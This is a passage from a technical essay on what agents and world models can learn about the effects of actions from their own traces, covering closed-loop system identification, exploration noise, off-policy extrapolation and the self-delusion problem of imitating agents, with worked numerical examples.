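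Other networks learn only to predict sequences, so researchers have to find out what they have encoded. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports an experiment with a language model trained on text shaped by a hidden variable with eight values. The researchers used 4,000 documents to fit a linear map from the model's activations to the beliefs of an optimal observer. On 1,000 more documents, the map recovered a somewhat noisier version of those beliefs. The text involved no actions, so there was no separate environment channel for the activations to represent.

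For an agent, the same method could succeed without showing that the network models the environment. Suppose a network predicts the traces of our error-free controller perfectly, using the five joint states. In modes β and γ, the network's state determines the belief about the hidden bit, so a linear map would recover that belief. We should therefore compare different visits to α rather than modes β and γ, since the surplus in α may be −2 on one visit and 3 on another. An environment model has to distinguish these visits in case someone supplies a hold, whereas a joint model can treat them as the same. A network may also store the surplus without using it, so supplying a hold and checking the prediction would be a more direct test.

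Baltieri and colleagues prove their results for ideal models and leave trained networks to future work, so it is an open question how far the results apply to real networks. For example, if the controller explores by erring with probability 0.001, a perfect joint model has to remember the surplus in α. A network that forgets the surplus will predict worse only when the controller then holds, about once in 2,500 steps, and for a few steps afterwards. Forgetting therefore adds very little to the training loss on such traces, so the network may learn something close to the five-state model even though the exact joint model is infinite.

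## What can an agent learn about actions it never takes?

Dividing the joint process by the policy gives the environment's response to every supported action, but this assumes we know the joint process exactly. A real agent fits a model to a finite record of its actions and observations. However long that record is, it can't determine how the environment responds to an action the policy never takes, so that information must come from another source.

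### Two environments with the same traces

For any policy π and environment μ, we can build a second environment μ′ that responds exactly as μ does to every supported action, but differs in any way we like in its responses to unsupported actions and to whatever follows them. As with the jammed sensor, every trace has the same probability in both environments, because the factors in the product formula agree when every action in the trace is supported, and a trace with an unsupported action has probability zero in both.

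Unlike the factorisation theorem, this argument doesn't require a stationary process. Since π can depend on the whole history, the argument also covers an agent whose policy changes as it learns, as long as the agent never tries the action.

Anything we compute from the traces also has the same distribution in both environments. A trained network is a function of its training data and some random numbers, so training produces each possible network with the same probability in both. Suppose an unbraked car slides at the bend with probability 0.30 in one environment and never slides in the other, and a learning method must identify the environment from the careful driver's traces alone. If it picks the first with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1 however many evenings of traces it is given, so its average accuracy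 across the two environments is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. A Bayesian who starts with odds of 3 to 1 between the environments will still have those odds after seeing the traces.

### Where the missing information can come from

A learner can form a justified belief about an untried action if its prior assumptions link that action to ones it has tried. Suppose we know that the road is one of two kinds. On the first, cars slide 2 per cent of the time when braked and 30 per cent when unbraked. On the second, the figures are 10 and 60 per cent. If the careful driver, who always brakes, slides on 10 evenings out of 500, the road is almost certainly of the first kind, and we can put the unbraked figure at 30 per cent. But the same data would fit equally well with a road where braked cars slide 2 per cent of the time and unbraked cars never do, which we excluded by assumption.

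An agent can also learn about actions it never takes if they share structure with actions it does take. If sliding depends only on the speed at which a car enters the bend, data from a car that arrives fast and brakes lightly also applies to a car that arrives more slowly and enters at the same speed without braking. A model with this structure can learn about holding speed from a driver who never holds it. But the traces include no unbraked cars, so they can't confirm that the structure holds for them.

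The agent can learn without such assumptions by following a different policy, provided that its choices don't respond to hidden facts. If the driver holds her speed on a random 1 per cent of evenings, she will do so about ten times in 1,000. One slide on those evenings rules out the environment where unbraked cars never slide. If unbraked cars slide 30 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no slide in ten attempts is less than 3 per cent.

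### A steering rule that fits too many models

The same problem can arise when the actions vary all the time. Let z be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and a the steering correction. The next distance z′ follows the rule

z′ = 0.9z + 0.8a

plus a random disturbance with mean zero. The driver steers by the policy a = −0.5z. Substituting this into the rule gives z′ = 0.9z − 0.4z = 0.5z, so a rival rule, z′ = 0.5z, in which steering has no effect at all, makes the same prediction at every step the driver ever takes.

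| State z | Action a | Does the policy take it? | True rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The rival isn't the only one. For any number γ, the rule

z′ = (0.9 + 0.5γ)z + (0.8 + γ)a

fits the traces equally well, because it differs from the true rule by γ(a + 0.5z), which is zero whenever a = −0.5z. The rival in the table has γ = −0.8. At z = 1 and a = 1 the prediction is 1.7 + 1.5γ, which can be any number. With γ = −2, steering even pushes the car the wrong way.

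Control engineers have known this example for half a century. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give it in general form and point out that knowing the regulator, their word for the policy, is no help. Knowing the coefficient 0.9 is enough, since the traces show that 0.9 minus half the steering coefficient equals 0.5. So is switching between two regulators. If the driver also spends some time steering by a = −0.25z, the traces from that period show z′ = 0.7z. We then have two equations for the unknown coefficients A and B:

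A − 0.5B = 0.5  and  A − 0.25B = 0.7

The only solution is A = 0.9 and B = 0.8. Each regulator is deterministic and uninformative about B when used alone.

### Identifying a machine without switching off its controller

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds models of machines from measurements. Engineers often have to measure in closed loop, with the regulator still running, because switching it off would be unsafe or would stop production. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that a linear system is identifiable under any feedback if the engineer can add an independent, sufficiently varied signal to every input. They also prove that without added signals, identification requires at least 1 + n_u/n_y different linear regulators, where n_u is the number of inputs and n_y the number of outputs. With one input and one output, two different regulators are enough.

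A single regulator is sometimes enough if it is complicated. Suppose our driver reacts one step late, so each action is −0.5 times the previous distance. The disturbances keep the current and previous distances from being proportional, so among rules of the form z′ = Az + Ba, only the true one fits. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a system with one input and one output under a fixed, noise-free linear regulator. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* extends conditions on the regulator's complexity to systems with several inputs and outputs.

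This is consistent with the two-environment argument. The history still determines the late driver's actions, and her traces perfectly fit a rule in which steering has no effect and the next distance is 0.9 times the current one minus 0.4 times the previous one. We excluded that rule by assuming that the previous distance has no direct effect. Gustavsson and colleagues make the same point about the order of a system, roughly the number of past steps that its rule involves. Identifiability can depend on the true order, and an engineer can't test whether the assumed order was right from the closed-loop data alone.

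Feedback sometimes makes an experiment more informative. Gustavsson and colleagues compare experiments on a simple system under a limit on how much its output may vary. The most informative experiment uses feedback to keep the output as steady as possible, then adds random variation to the input until the output varies as much as the limit allows. Except in a degenerate case, no experiment without feedback is as informative.

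### What counts as enough variation

Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal a system's dynamics. Gustavsson and colleagues cite Åström and Bohlin's *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (1967), first presented at a symposium in 1965, for the concept. Under the modern definition in *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005), a single input signal is persistently exciting of order L if no weighted sum of L successive values, with weights that are not all zero, stays at zero throughout the record. A constant signal has order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A long sequence of random numbers satisfies the definition for any L that is small compared with its length.

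Willems and colleagues consider linear systems without disturbances in which the input can steer the state anywhere. They prove that if the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1, where n is the number of state variables, then the recorded inputs and states vary in every direction. In the steering example, an input of order 2 therefore gives pairs (z, a) that don't all lie on one line. For a system this small, their bound on the length of the record is only five measurements.

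Under the policy a = −0.5z, all the pairs lie on one line. Without disturbances, each action would be half the one before, so the input would have order 1 and the theorem wouldn't apply. With disturbances, the actions vary irregularly and can be persistently exciting of any order, yet the pairs still lie on the line. So when the policy responds to a disturbed system, even highly varied actions don't guarantee that the pairs will spread beyond a line. The excitation that matters here is the variation left in the actions once the state or history is fixed, and this policy leaves none. For the same reason, Gustavsson and colleagues state their condition in terms of the added signal, not the total input.

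### Identification from images and other indirect observations

The classical results assume that the engineer measures the inputs and outputs directly. A world model usually has to infer the state from camera images or other complicated observations, so it might learn a poor representation of the state as well as a wrong rule for how actions change it. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, July 2026) gives conditions that rule out both errors for a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts an encoded version of the next observation instead of its pixels.

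The environment has a hidden state z that the agent sees only through an unknown invertible function, x = g(z). The state changes linearly, z′ = Az + Ba + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the distribution of states doesn't change over time. An encoder h turns each observation into a code, and a predictor F predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Training minimises the squared prediction error while forcing the codes to have a standard Gaussian distribution, since otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same code.

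The conditions concern two quantities, which Zhang and colleagues call margins. The representation margin determines whether the encoder recovers the state. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. The margin is

γ_rep = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In this setting, an eigenvalue is the fraction of the variance along one direction of the state that the current state and action predict. If the most predictable direction has an eigenvalue of 0.6, no purely nonlinear feature of the state, such as the square of a coordinate, can have a predictable fraction above 0.36. A second direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 is more predictable than any such feature, so the best encoder keeps it. If its eigenvalue were 0.2, the encoder might do better by replacing it with a nonlinear function of the first direction.

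The transition margin determines whether the predictor recovers the effect of the actions:

ρ = λ_min(E[Cov(a | z)])

The transition margin is the variance that remains in the actions once the state is fixed, measured in the direction where that variance is smallest. A driver who varies her steering at random but always sets the throttle according to the state has a transition margin of zero.

If both margins are positive, every model that reaches the lowest possible training loss satisfies

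h(g(z)) = Qz  and  F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

for some rotation or reflection Q. The model has then found the true state and the true average effect of every action, apart from its choice of axes. The formula for F holds even for actions far from any in a typical data set. A Gaussian policy with a positive margin gives some probability to every region of actions, and the theorem requires F to be continuous, so F can't be wrong anywhere without adding to the expected loss.

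### A small error on familiar actions can be a large one elsewhere

The theorem describes a perfect minimum over the whole distribution, which no real training run reaches. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask what a small remaining error can hide. We can work out their answer for the steering example by adding exploration noise to the policy:

a = −0.5z + sη

Here η is a standard Gaussian random number and s is the standard deviation of the noise, so the transition margin is s². A rule with parameter γ is wrong by γ(a + 0.5z), which is now γsη. Its average squared error on the policy's own actions, beyond what the disturbance makes unavoidable, is

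d = γ²s²

If the supplied actions vary more widely, with the same average at each state but a standard deviation of 1 around it, the error becomes γη and its average square is γ² = d/s². With s = 0.1, the average squared error grows by a factor of 100.

Zhang and colleagues prove in general that, for every d > 0, there is a continuous predictor with an excess error of exactly d on the policy's actions and d/ρ on the broader ones. When exploration noise has standard deviation s in every direction, the excess error on the broader actions is d/s². They construct this predictor by adding an error to the true predictor along the action direction that varies least, as changing γ from 0 does here.

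The table shows roughly how many steps of data it takes to reject the rival rule z′ = 0.5z, assuming a Gaussian disturbance with variance 0.75. We count the rival as rejected when the expected evidence favours the true rule by 20 to 1.

| Exploration noise s | Rival's excess error on the policy's actions | Rival's error on broader actions | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 7 |
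| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.0064 | 0.64 | 700 |
| 0.01 | 0.000064 | 0.64 | 70,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | no number is enough |

Some predictor has an error 1/s² times as large on the broader set of actions as on the policy's own, but this factor is not an upper bound for every predictor. A model that is wrong only about the coefficient of 0.5 linking successive states under the policy has the same error on both sets. In the steering example, ordinary regression on a long record has an expected ratio of (1 + 1/s²)/2, or about 50 when s = 0.1. A nonlinear model can have a ratio far above 100 if it follows the true rule closely within half a unit of the policy's usual action and is wildly wrong beyond that. With s = 0.1, actions beyond that range are more than five standard deviations away and the policy takes them less than once in a million steps, but they make up over half of the broader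 set.

### What Zhang and colleagues found in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested these ideas in simulated environments with two-dimensional states and actions. They turned states into observations using four functions, which they call spiral, parabolic, sinusoidal and wave. For each function and setting, they trained a model five times, on 100,000 one-step transitions per run.

They first kept the actions fully random and varied the representation margin from below zero to above it. Errors in both the recovered state and the predicted transitions fell smoothly as the margin rose, with no jump at zero. This fits the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so a model may still recover the state when the margin is negative.

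The next experiment varied s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each action combined a response to the state with random noise, and the researchers reduced the response as they increased the noise to keep the overall spread of actions constant. They tested every model on the same broader set of actions, which had a standard deviation of 2. At s = 0, the models predicted accurately on the policy's own actions but made large errors on the broader set. They had learned the combined effect of state and policy without separating A from B. As s increased, the errors on the broader set shrank and the models separated A from B better. The encoder recovered the state well at every value of s. Because the broader set differed from the one in the theorem, the experiment tests the trend but not the exact factor 1/s².

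The researchers then used the models for planning. A planner considered 210 sequences, each repeating a single action for six steps, and chose the one whose predicted end point was closest to a goal. The researchers ran the chosen sequence in the true environment without noise and measured how far from the goal it ended. They averaged this distance over 180 goals that at least one sequence could reach exactly. With little exploration noise in the training data, the planner often chose sequences that ended far from where the model predicted. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as exploration noise increased and was close to zero at the highest levels, for all four observation functions.

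These environments satisfy the theorem's linear and Gaussian assumptions by design, and the observations always contain the full state. A robot's camera, however, can't capture what is behind objects, and contact between a hand and a cup is far from linear. The guarantee also covers only the average next state, not the full distribution. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism operates in trained networks, but they don't measure how large the errors would be in a realistic system.

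Changing the training objective doesn't remove the limit. Some methods train the encoder to help recover the action from what followed. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026) prove in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* that when such a method estimates the action by regression, seeing the next state can reduce the squared error by at most the action variance that the history doesn't explain. They propose identifying the true action among alternatives that were plausible after the same history, which raised average planning success from 51.5 to 60.8 per cent across five simulated control tasks and two planners. But if the policy were deterministic, the true action would be the only plausible one, so there would be no alternatives to distinguish it from.

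### The price of trying other actions

Exploration noise makes the car weave, so an agent must accept some loss of performance in order to learn. Suppose the loss at each step is 11z² + 16a². Then a = −0.5z is the best policy for the true rule, and any deviation from it worsens performance. But rules with other values of γ look the same under this policy and have different best policies. If γ = −0.8, for instance, steering does nothing, so the best action is always zero.

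Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, studies this trade-off for linear systems with quadratic costs. He calls a change in the system invisible if it does not affect behaviour under the current best policy. Regret is how much higher an agent's total cost is than that of an agent that knows the true system. For systems close to a known starting model, Liu proves that if some invisible change would alter the best policy, the worst-case regret of even the best learning method grows like the square root of the number of steps. If only visible changes would alter it, the regret grows logarithmically. Our example belongs to the square-root case if both coefficients are unknown. If the agent already knows the coefficient 0.9, any change in the other is visible, and the regret is logarithmic.

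### Extending a model beyond its data

When an action is too dangerous or expensive to try, an agent has to rely on assumptions to predict its effects. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a new policy into a part that the data determine and a part that comes from situations where the old policy never took the action. For the second part, they give an interval because their weak assumption doesn't support a single estimate.

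Suppose a driver holds her speed at gentle bends but always brakes at sharp ones. On a sharpness scale from 0 to 1, the sharpest bend she takes without braking is 0.4, where unbraked cars slide 10 per cent of the time. For a bend of sharpness 0.6, we know without further assumptions only that the probability of sliding without braking lies between 0 and 1. If we also assume that this probability changes by at most 0.5 per unit of sharpness, it must lie between 0 and 0.2. At sharpness 1, which is further from the data, the same assumption gives a wider range, from 0 to 0.4.

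This kind of smoothness assumption requires a maximum rate of change and a measure of how similar two situations are. Khan and colleagues stress that the measure of similarity has to come from knowledge of the subject, and they suggest varying the maximum rate to see how much the conclusion depends on it. The data can show that a proposed rate is too low, if the outcome changes faster than that among the gentle bends, but not that it is high enough for the sharp ones. If tyres suddenly lose their grip at sharpness 0.5, the interval may exclude the truth, however much data we have from below 0.4.

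Known physics can give a single answer where smoothness gives a range. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) finds that when a linear system with d_X state variables and d_U inputs runs under its optimal policy, the traces typically leave d_X × d_U combinations of coefficients undetermined. For ten state variables and three inputs, that is 30 out of 130. The matrix B, which describes the direct effects of the actions, has the same number of coefficients, and an engineer who knows B can work out the rest from the policy's traces. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) notes that knowing A, which describes how the state evolves without any action, is also enough if the policy's response to the state uses every input independently.

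Partial knowledge helps too. If an engineer knows only that the steering coefficient lies between 0.5 and 1, then γ lies between −0.3 and 0.2, and the prediction at z = 1 and a = 1 lies between 1.25 and 2. This range rules out the rival's prediction of 0.5.

Such knowledge has to come from evidence other than the traces it supplements. An engineer might learn the coefficient 0.9 by letting go of the wheel on a test track, or measure the steering mechanism on a bench before fitting it to the car. Both are experiments under a different policy, and a law of physics summarises many such experiments. This evidence justifies predictions beyond the traces as far as it covers the mechanism in question. Bench tests of the steering would justify predictions for sharper turns than the driver ever makes, but only up to the angle at which the tyres begin to skid, because the tests didn't include the tyres.

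## When does an observed action mislead about a chosen one?

Predictions can also go wrong for actions that are common in the data. Whoever took an action had a reason for it, and that reason may be evidence about the world. The evidence disappears when someone else takes the same action for a different reason.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner watches many rounds but sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside it.

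Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box opened. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The learner should therefore expect a prize with certainty, and as long as the expert is playing, this prediction never fails.

Now the learner plays, choosing box 1 by tossing a coin. The coin gives box 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is, so

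P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

To predict the outcome, we average over the two arrangements with these probabilities:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The location of the prize is a confounder because it determines both the expert's choice and what the chosen box contains. A learner that treated its own choice like the expert's would expect a prize whichever box it opened, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. The back-door formula avoids this error by averaging over the hidden location using its probabilities before the action.

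Their remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions and to update only on what follows them. After an action a and an observation o, the two rules are

observed action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The second rule leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action. If the learner opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second rule correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog.

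To apply the remedy, the learner has to know what causes what. Suppose instead that a conjuror slips the prize into whichever box someone opens. The records would look the same, but a blind choice would always win. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing the causal order of θ and a, after which conditioning and intervening agree. The learner can't work out which game it is in by watching the expert for more rounds.

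### When failure increases confidence

The error can grow over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The learner has an exact model of the expert and the machine but doesn't know which arm is best. It imitates the expert by drawing each action from the model's prediction of what the expert would do next.

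Suppose the learner's first pull is arm 3, which pays nothing. Treated as an intervention, the pull lowers the probability that arm 3 is best from 0.2 to

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

Treated as an observation of the expert, the same pull raises it to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33

The choice of arm 3 multiplies its odds relative to any other arm by 6, and the failure divides them by only 3. Each unsuccessful pull therefore doubles the odds in favour of the arm that failed.

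Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each rule. In one run with conditioning, the learner pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although it was a wrong arm and gave a reward only five times. In another, the learner settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. With interventions, the learner tried more arms early on, and in the last five rounds of the three runs it chose the best arm 14 times out of 15. Six short runs only illustrate the problem, but the odds calculation shows why the learner gets stuck.

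### Traces selected by their own observations

A learner can make a similar mistake when nothing is hidden. Suppose pressing button a makes a light show 1 or 0 with equal probability. The policy then presses button b if the light showed 1 and button c if it showed 0. In 1,000 traces, the light shows 1 after a about 500 times, and in 400 of those it shows 1 again after b.

We want the probability that both observations are 1 when someone supplies a and then b. It's tempting to take all the traces that contain this action sequence and count how many show two 1s. That gives 400/500 = 0.8, and it makes the first observation look certain to be 1. But the policy chose those traces by looking at the first observation. The correct calculation takes one step at a time, counting at each step only what follows the history so far:

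μ(1, 1 ‖ a, b) = μ(1 ‖ a) × μ(1 ‖ a, 1, b) = 500/1,000 × 400/500 = 0.4

A policy is blind if it chooses actions without regard to earlier observations. Bowling, McCracken and colleagues (2006), in *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies*, found that most existing methods for learning these test-based models required data from a blind policy, though this requirement was sometimes unstated. They proposed one correction for known policies and another for unknown ones.

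If we know the policy, we can reweight the traces. Suppose it presses b with probability 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0. The sequence "a, b" then appears in about 450 traces whose first observation is 1 and 50 whose first observation is 0, so a simple count estimates the probability of a first 1 as 0.9. Dividing each count by the probability of pressing b gives 450/0.9 = 500 and 50/0.1 = 500, which returns the estimate to 0.5. But each of the 50 rare traces now counts ten times, which amplifies any chance variation among them. Hefny, Downey and Gordon (2017) cite this high variance and the need to know the policy as drawbacks of reweighting in *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems*. They instead assume blind training data, which lets them treat do(a) as ordinary conditioning, although the policy that later uses their model need not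 be blind.

The stepwise calculation doesn't require the policy's probabilities, but it does require the learner to keep whatever the policy reacted to. If the learner discards the first light when compressing the history, the light becomes a hidden influence on the choice of b, and the stepwise estimate can fail too.

Blind data collection avoids the bias but can waste data. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient way to compute exploration policies that respond to observations, and these policies greatly reduced the data needed for an accurate model.

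An action's results can also affect how much data is collected on it. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (2017) examines ways to estimate how a new policy would perform from data collected under old ones. It considers an action that succeeds half the time and a policy that abandons it after the first failure. A run of N attempts has N − 1 successes, and the success rate within a run averages 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. This average is too low because half the runs consist of a single failure, and they count as much as the longer, more successful runs. Pooling the attempts from many runs removes the bias, since an average run has two attempts and one success. According to the paper, estimates based on reweighting stay unbiased even when earlier rewards influence the policy.

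### When seeing and choosing agree

For a general history h and hidden fact θ, the two predictions are

P(o | h, a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, h, a) P(θ | h, a)

P(o | h, do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, h, a) P(θ | h)

Predictions from an observed action and from a chosen one average the same responses of the environment, but with different probabilities for θ. They agree if the action carries no information about θ beyond what the history gives. They therefore agree under Yang and colleagues' condition, which requires the history to contain everything the policy used except random numbers unrelated to the environment. In the two-box game, a learner who is told θ before choosing can safely condition on its own action.

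The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the expert prefers the left-hand door when in a good mood, and both doors lead to the same room, the mood is a hidden cause of the action but not of the outcome. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference between an observed and a chosen action may be small in practice if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

An agent that learns from a complete record of its own behaviour meets the condition almost automatically, because its policy can only respond to inputs that are in the record. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers usually treat actions as supplied inputs, not as evidence about θ. Problems return if the world model receives less information than the policy, for example a low-resolution copy of a camera image that the policy receives at full resolution.

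Logs of someone else's behaviour can mislead a learner when that person acted on information the learner lacks. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a corridor beside a pool of lava. An expert who can feel the wind walks forward when it is favourable and waits when it would push them into the lava, so walking forward never leads into the lava in the logs. A learner that can't feel the wind and concludes from the logs that walking forward is safe will do it even when the wind would push it into the lava.

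The logs still limit how wrong the lesson can be. Suppose the expert walks forward 60 per cent of the time and is always safe. Then

P(safe | do(forward)) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u

where u is the probability that walking forward would have been safe on the occasions when the expert waited. The logs don't determine u, so the answer lies between 0.6 and 1. In the two-box game, the expert opens box 1 half the time, and the same reasoning gives a probability of winning between 0.5 and 1. The lower limit is correct if the expert knows where the prize is, and the upper one if the conjuror is at work.

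Huang and colleagues train an agent on a pessimistic model compatible with the logs. In simulated tasks with this kind of confounding, the agent reached its goals substantially more often than one trained by the standard method. For continuous actions, the method also requires a smoothness assumption.

### Agents made from predictive models

A system trained only to predict can also act, if at each step it takes the action it predicts a capable agent would take. Language models generate text this way, and each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, most people who named an author knew who it was, so the model may treat its guess as reliable information when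 predicting what comes next, and may go on to elaborate the mistake.

More training text of the same kind doesn't remove the error, because the predictions are correct for the people who wrote the text. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The agent acts without knowing the hidden fact, and then an expert who knows it reveals what they would have done. Training adjusts the agent's predicted action towards the expert's, but the agent's own action stays in its history and determines what it observes next. If training succeeds, the agent treats its past actions as interventions when it makes predictions.

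The expert has to be present for this. Suppose we have only logs, and the agent opens box 2 in a round where the expert opened box 1. The log doesn't record what was in box 2. If we continue with a log in which the expert opened box 2, the agent will find a prize, because that log comes from a different round, in which the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the logs contain every possible sequence, and that solving it from logs alone requires assumptions about the confounder.

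Douglas and colleagues correct the error without an expert by training the model further on the results of its own actions. The model can't have based those actions on facts it never received, so in the new data its actions are no longer evidence about those facts. They test this on a padlock with 15 two-way switches. The first ten digits of its code are always the same, and the last five vary between games. The initial training data come from experts who know the whole code and open the lock in at most 15 moves.

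A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned from these games that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches. When it played, it also predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the predicted and true probabilities of success using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. After further training on the model's own games, with its failures labelled, the divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

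After this training, the model's predictions about its own success were much more accurate, but its play had barely improved, with the lock opened in 17.1 per cent of games, up from 16.3 per cent. A model trained from scratch on random play succeeded in only 0.05 per cent of games, so the first model had learned a great deal from the experts' games despite the confounding.

The fix depends on feedback from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model later trains on its own output without such feedback, the training will confirm its errors. The padlock experiment provided feedback by recording whether the lock opened in each game. Douglas and colleagues suggest that further training language models to be assistants may reduce self-delusion in the same way, but they tested only small models on simple games.

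### Planning as if someone else will finish

Douglas and colleagues identify a related error that involves no hidden fact about the environment. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and we then ask it what a winning player does first. Half the players start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to win, which is 1/8 of all players. Half start with a heart, and half of those win, which is 1/4 of all players. So

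P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

An agent that follows this prediction usually starts with a heart, although after a diamond it would play the remaining rounds perfectly. The model correctly captures how the cards work, but its prediction about the first card depends on how the random players continued, and the new agent continues differently. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

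Training on the agent's own winning games corrects this step by step. The new agent starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time and then always wins, and it starts with a heart 2/3 of the time and wins half of those games. Wins after the two openings are now equally common, so the next agent starts with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Agent | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
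|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| After one round | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After two rounds | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After three rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After four rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite game of fixed length, provided the original players gave every action a positive probability. The first round makes a diamond less likely before later rounds make it more likely, so a short experiment could mislead about the final result.

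They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it for winning moves. Against a random opponent, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games, counting a draw as half a point. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theorem guarantees only that it vanishes in the limit.

### Universal imitation

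If an agent's own actions are never evidence, it has to learn how to behave from something else. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes that it learn from what others do, and builds a general theory of agency on this idea. In this theory, reward is one kind of observation among many, and maximising it is one of the patterns an agent can learn.

The agent starts with every computer program that could generate a complete interaction history, including the actions. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers sequences that an observer only watches. After each step, the agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to the latest observation, ignoring the probability the program gave to the agent's action. It then picks a program at random according to the weights and takes the action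 that program generates.

An agent must leave its own actions out of the evidence it uses to weigh programs. Suppose two programs predict the same observations but different actions. If actions counted as evidence, the agent's random choices would shift weight towards whichever program happened to match them. The agent would grow more confident in that program without having learned anything about the world.

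Other people's actions reach the agent as observations, so they do count as evidence. Suppose a page shows nine pictures of birds with their names and a tenth picture with no name. Ortega calls the nine names third-party actions. The tenth picture has a counterfactual action, which is the name that would have appeared if the world, rather than the agent, had filled the gap. He proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's choices and these counterfactual actions is finite, even over an infinite future. Large deviations therefore happen only finitely often, and if there is always exactly one right continuation, the expected number of mistakes is finite.

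The proof starts with the gaps that the world fills. The agent's mixture always includes the true program with at least its initial weight. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent's total expected excess error on these gaps is at most 1,000 bits. Ortega then assumes that a coin decides who fills each gap, and that its bias ρ towards the agent depends only on the history visible to the agent. With Δ for the expected error at a gap, given that history,

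E[sum of Δ over the agent's gaps] = E[sum of ρ/(1 − ρ) × Δ over the world's gaps]

With a fair coin, the limit for the agent's gaps is also 1,000 bits. If the agent has to fill nine gaps in ten, the limit is 9,000 bits.

The coin assumption is the most demanding part of the theory. A student who sees worked answers in a textbook and blanks in an exam can tell the two situations apart. If an agent can too, a program may predict every worked answer perfectly and still fill the blanks with anything. Neither the worked answers nor the agent's own answers count against such a program. Ortega acknowledges this and rules the case out by requiring that the agent not know in advance who will fill the gap.

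The guarantee also compares the agent's predictions with those anyone could make from the visible history, not with predictions that use what the demonstrator knew. In the two-box game, the expert's choices look random to the agent, so it would learn to open each box half the time. This matches the expert's frequencies but wins only half as often. Universal imitation keeps the agent from mistaking its own actions for evidence, but the agent still lacks the information the expert had.

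### What would have happened this time

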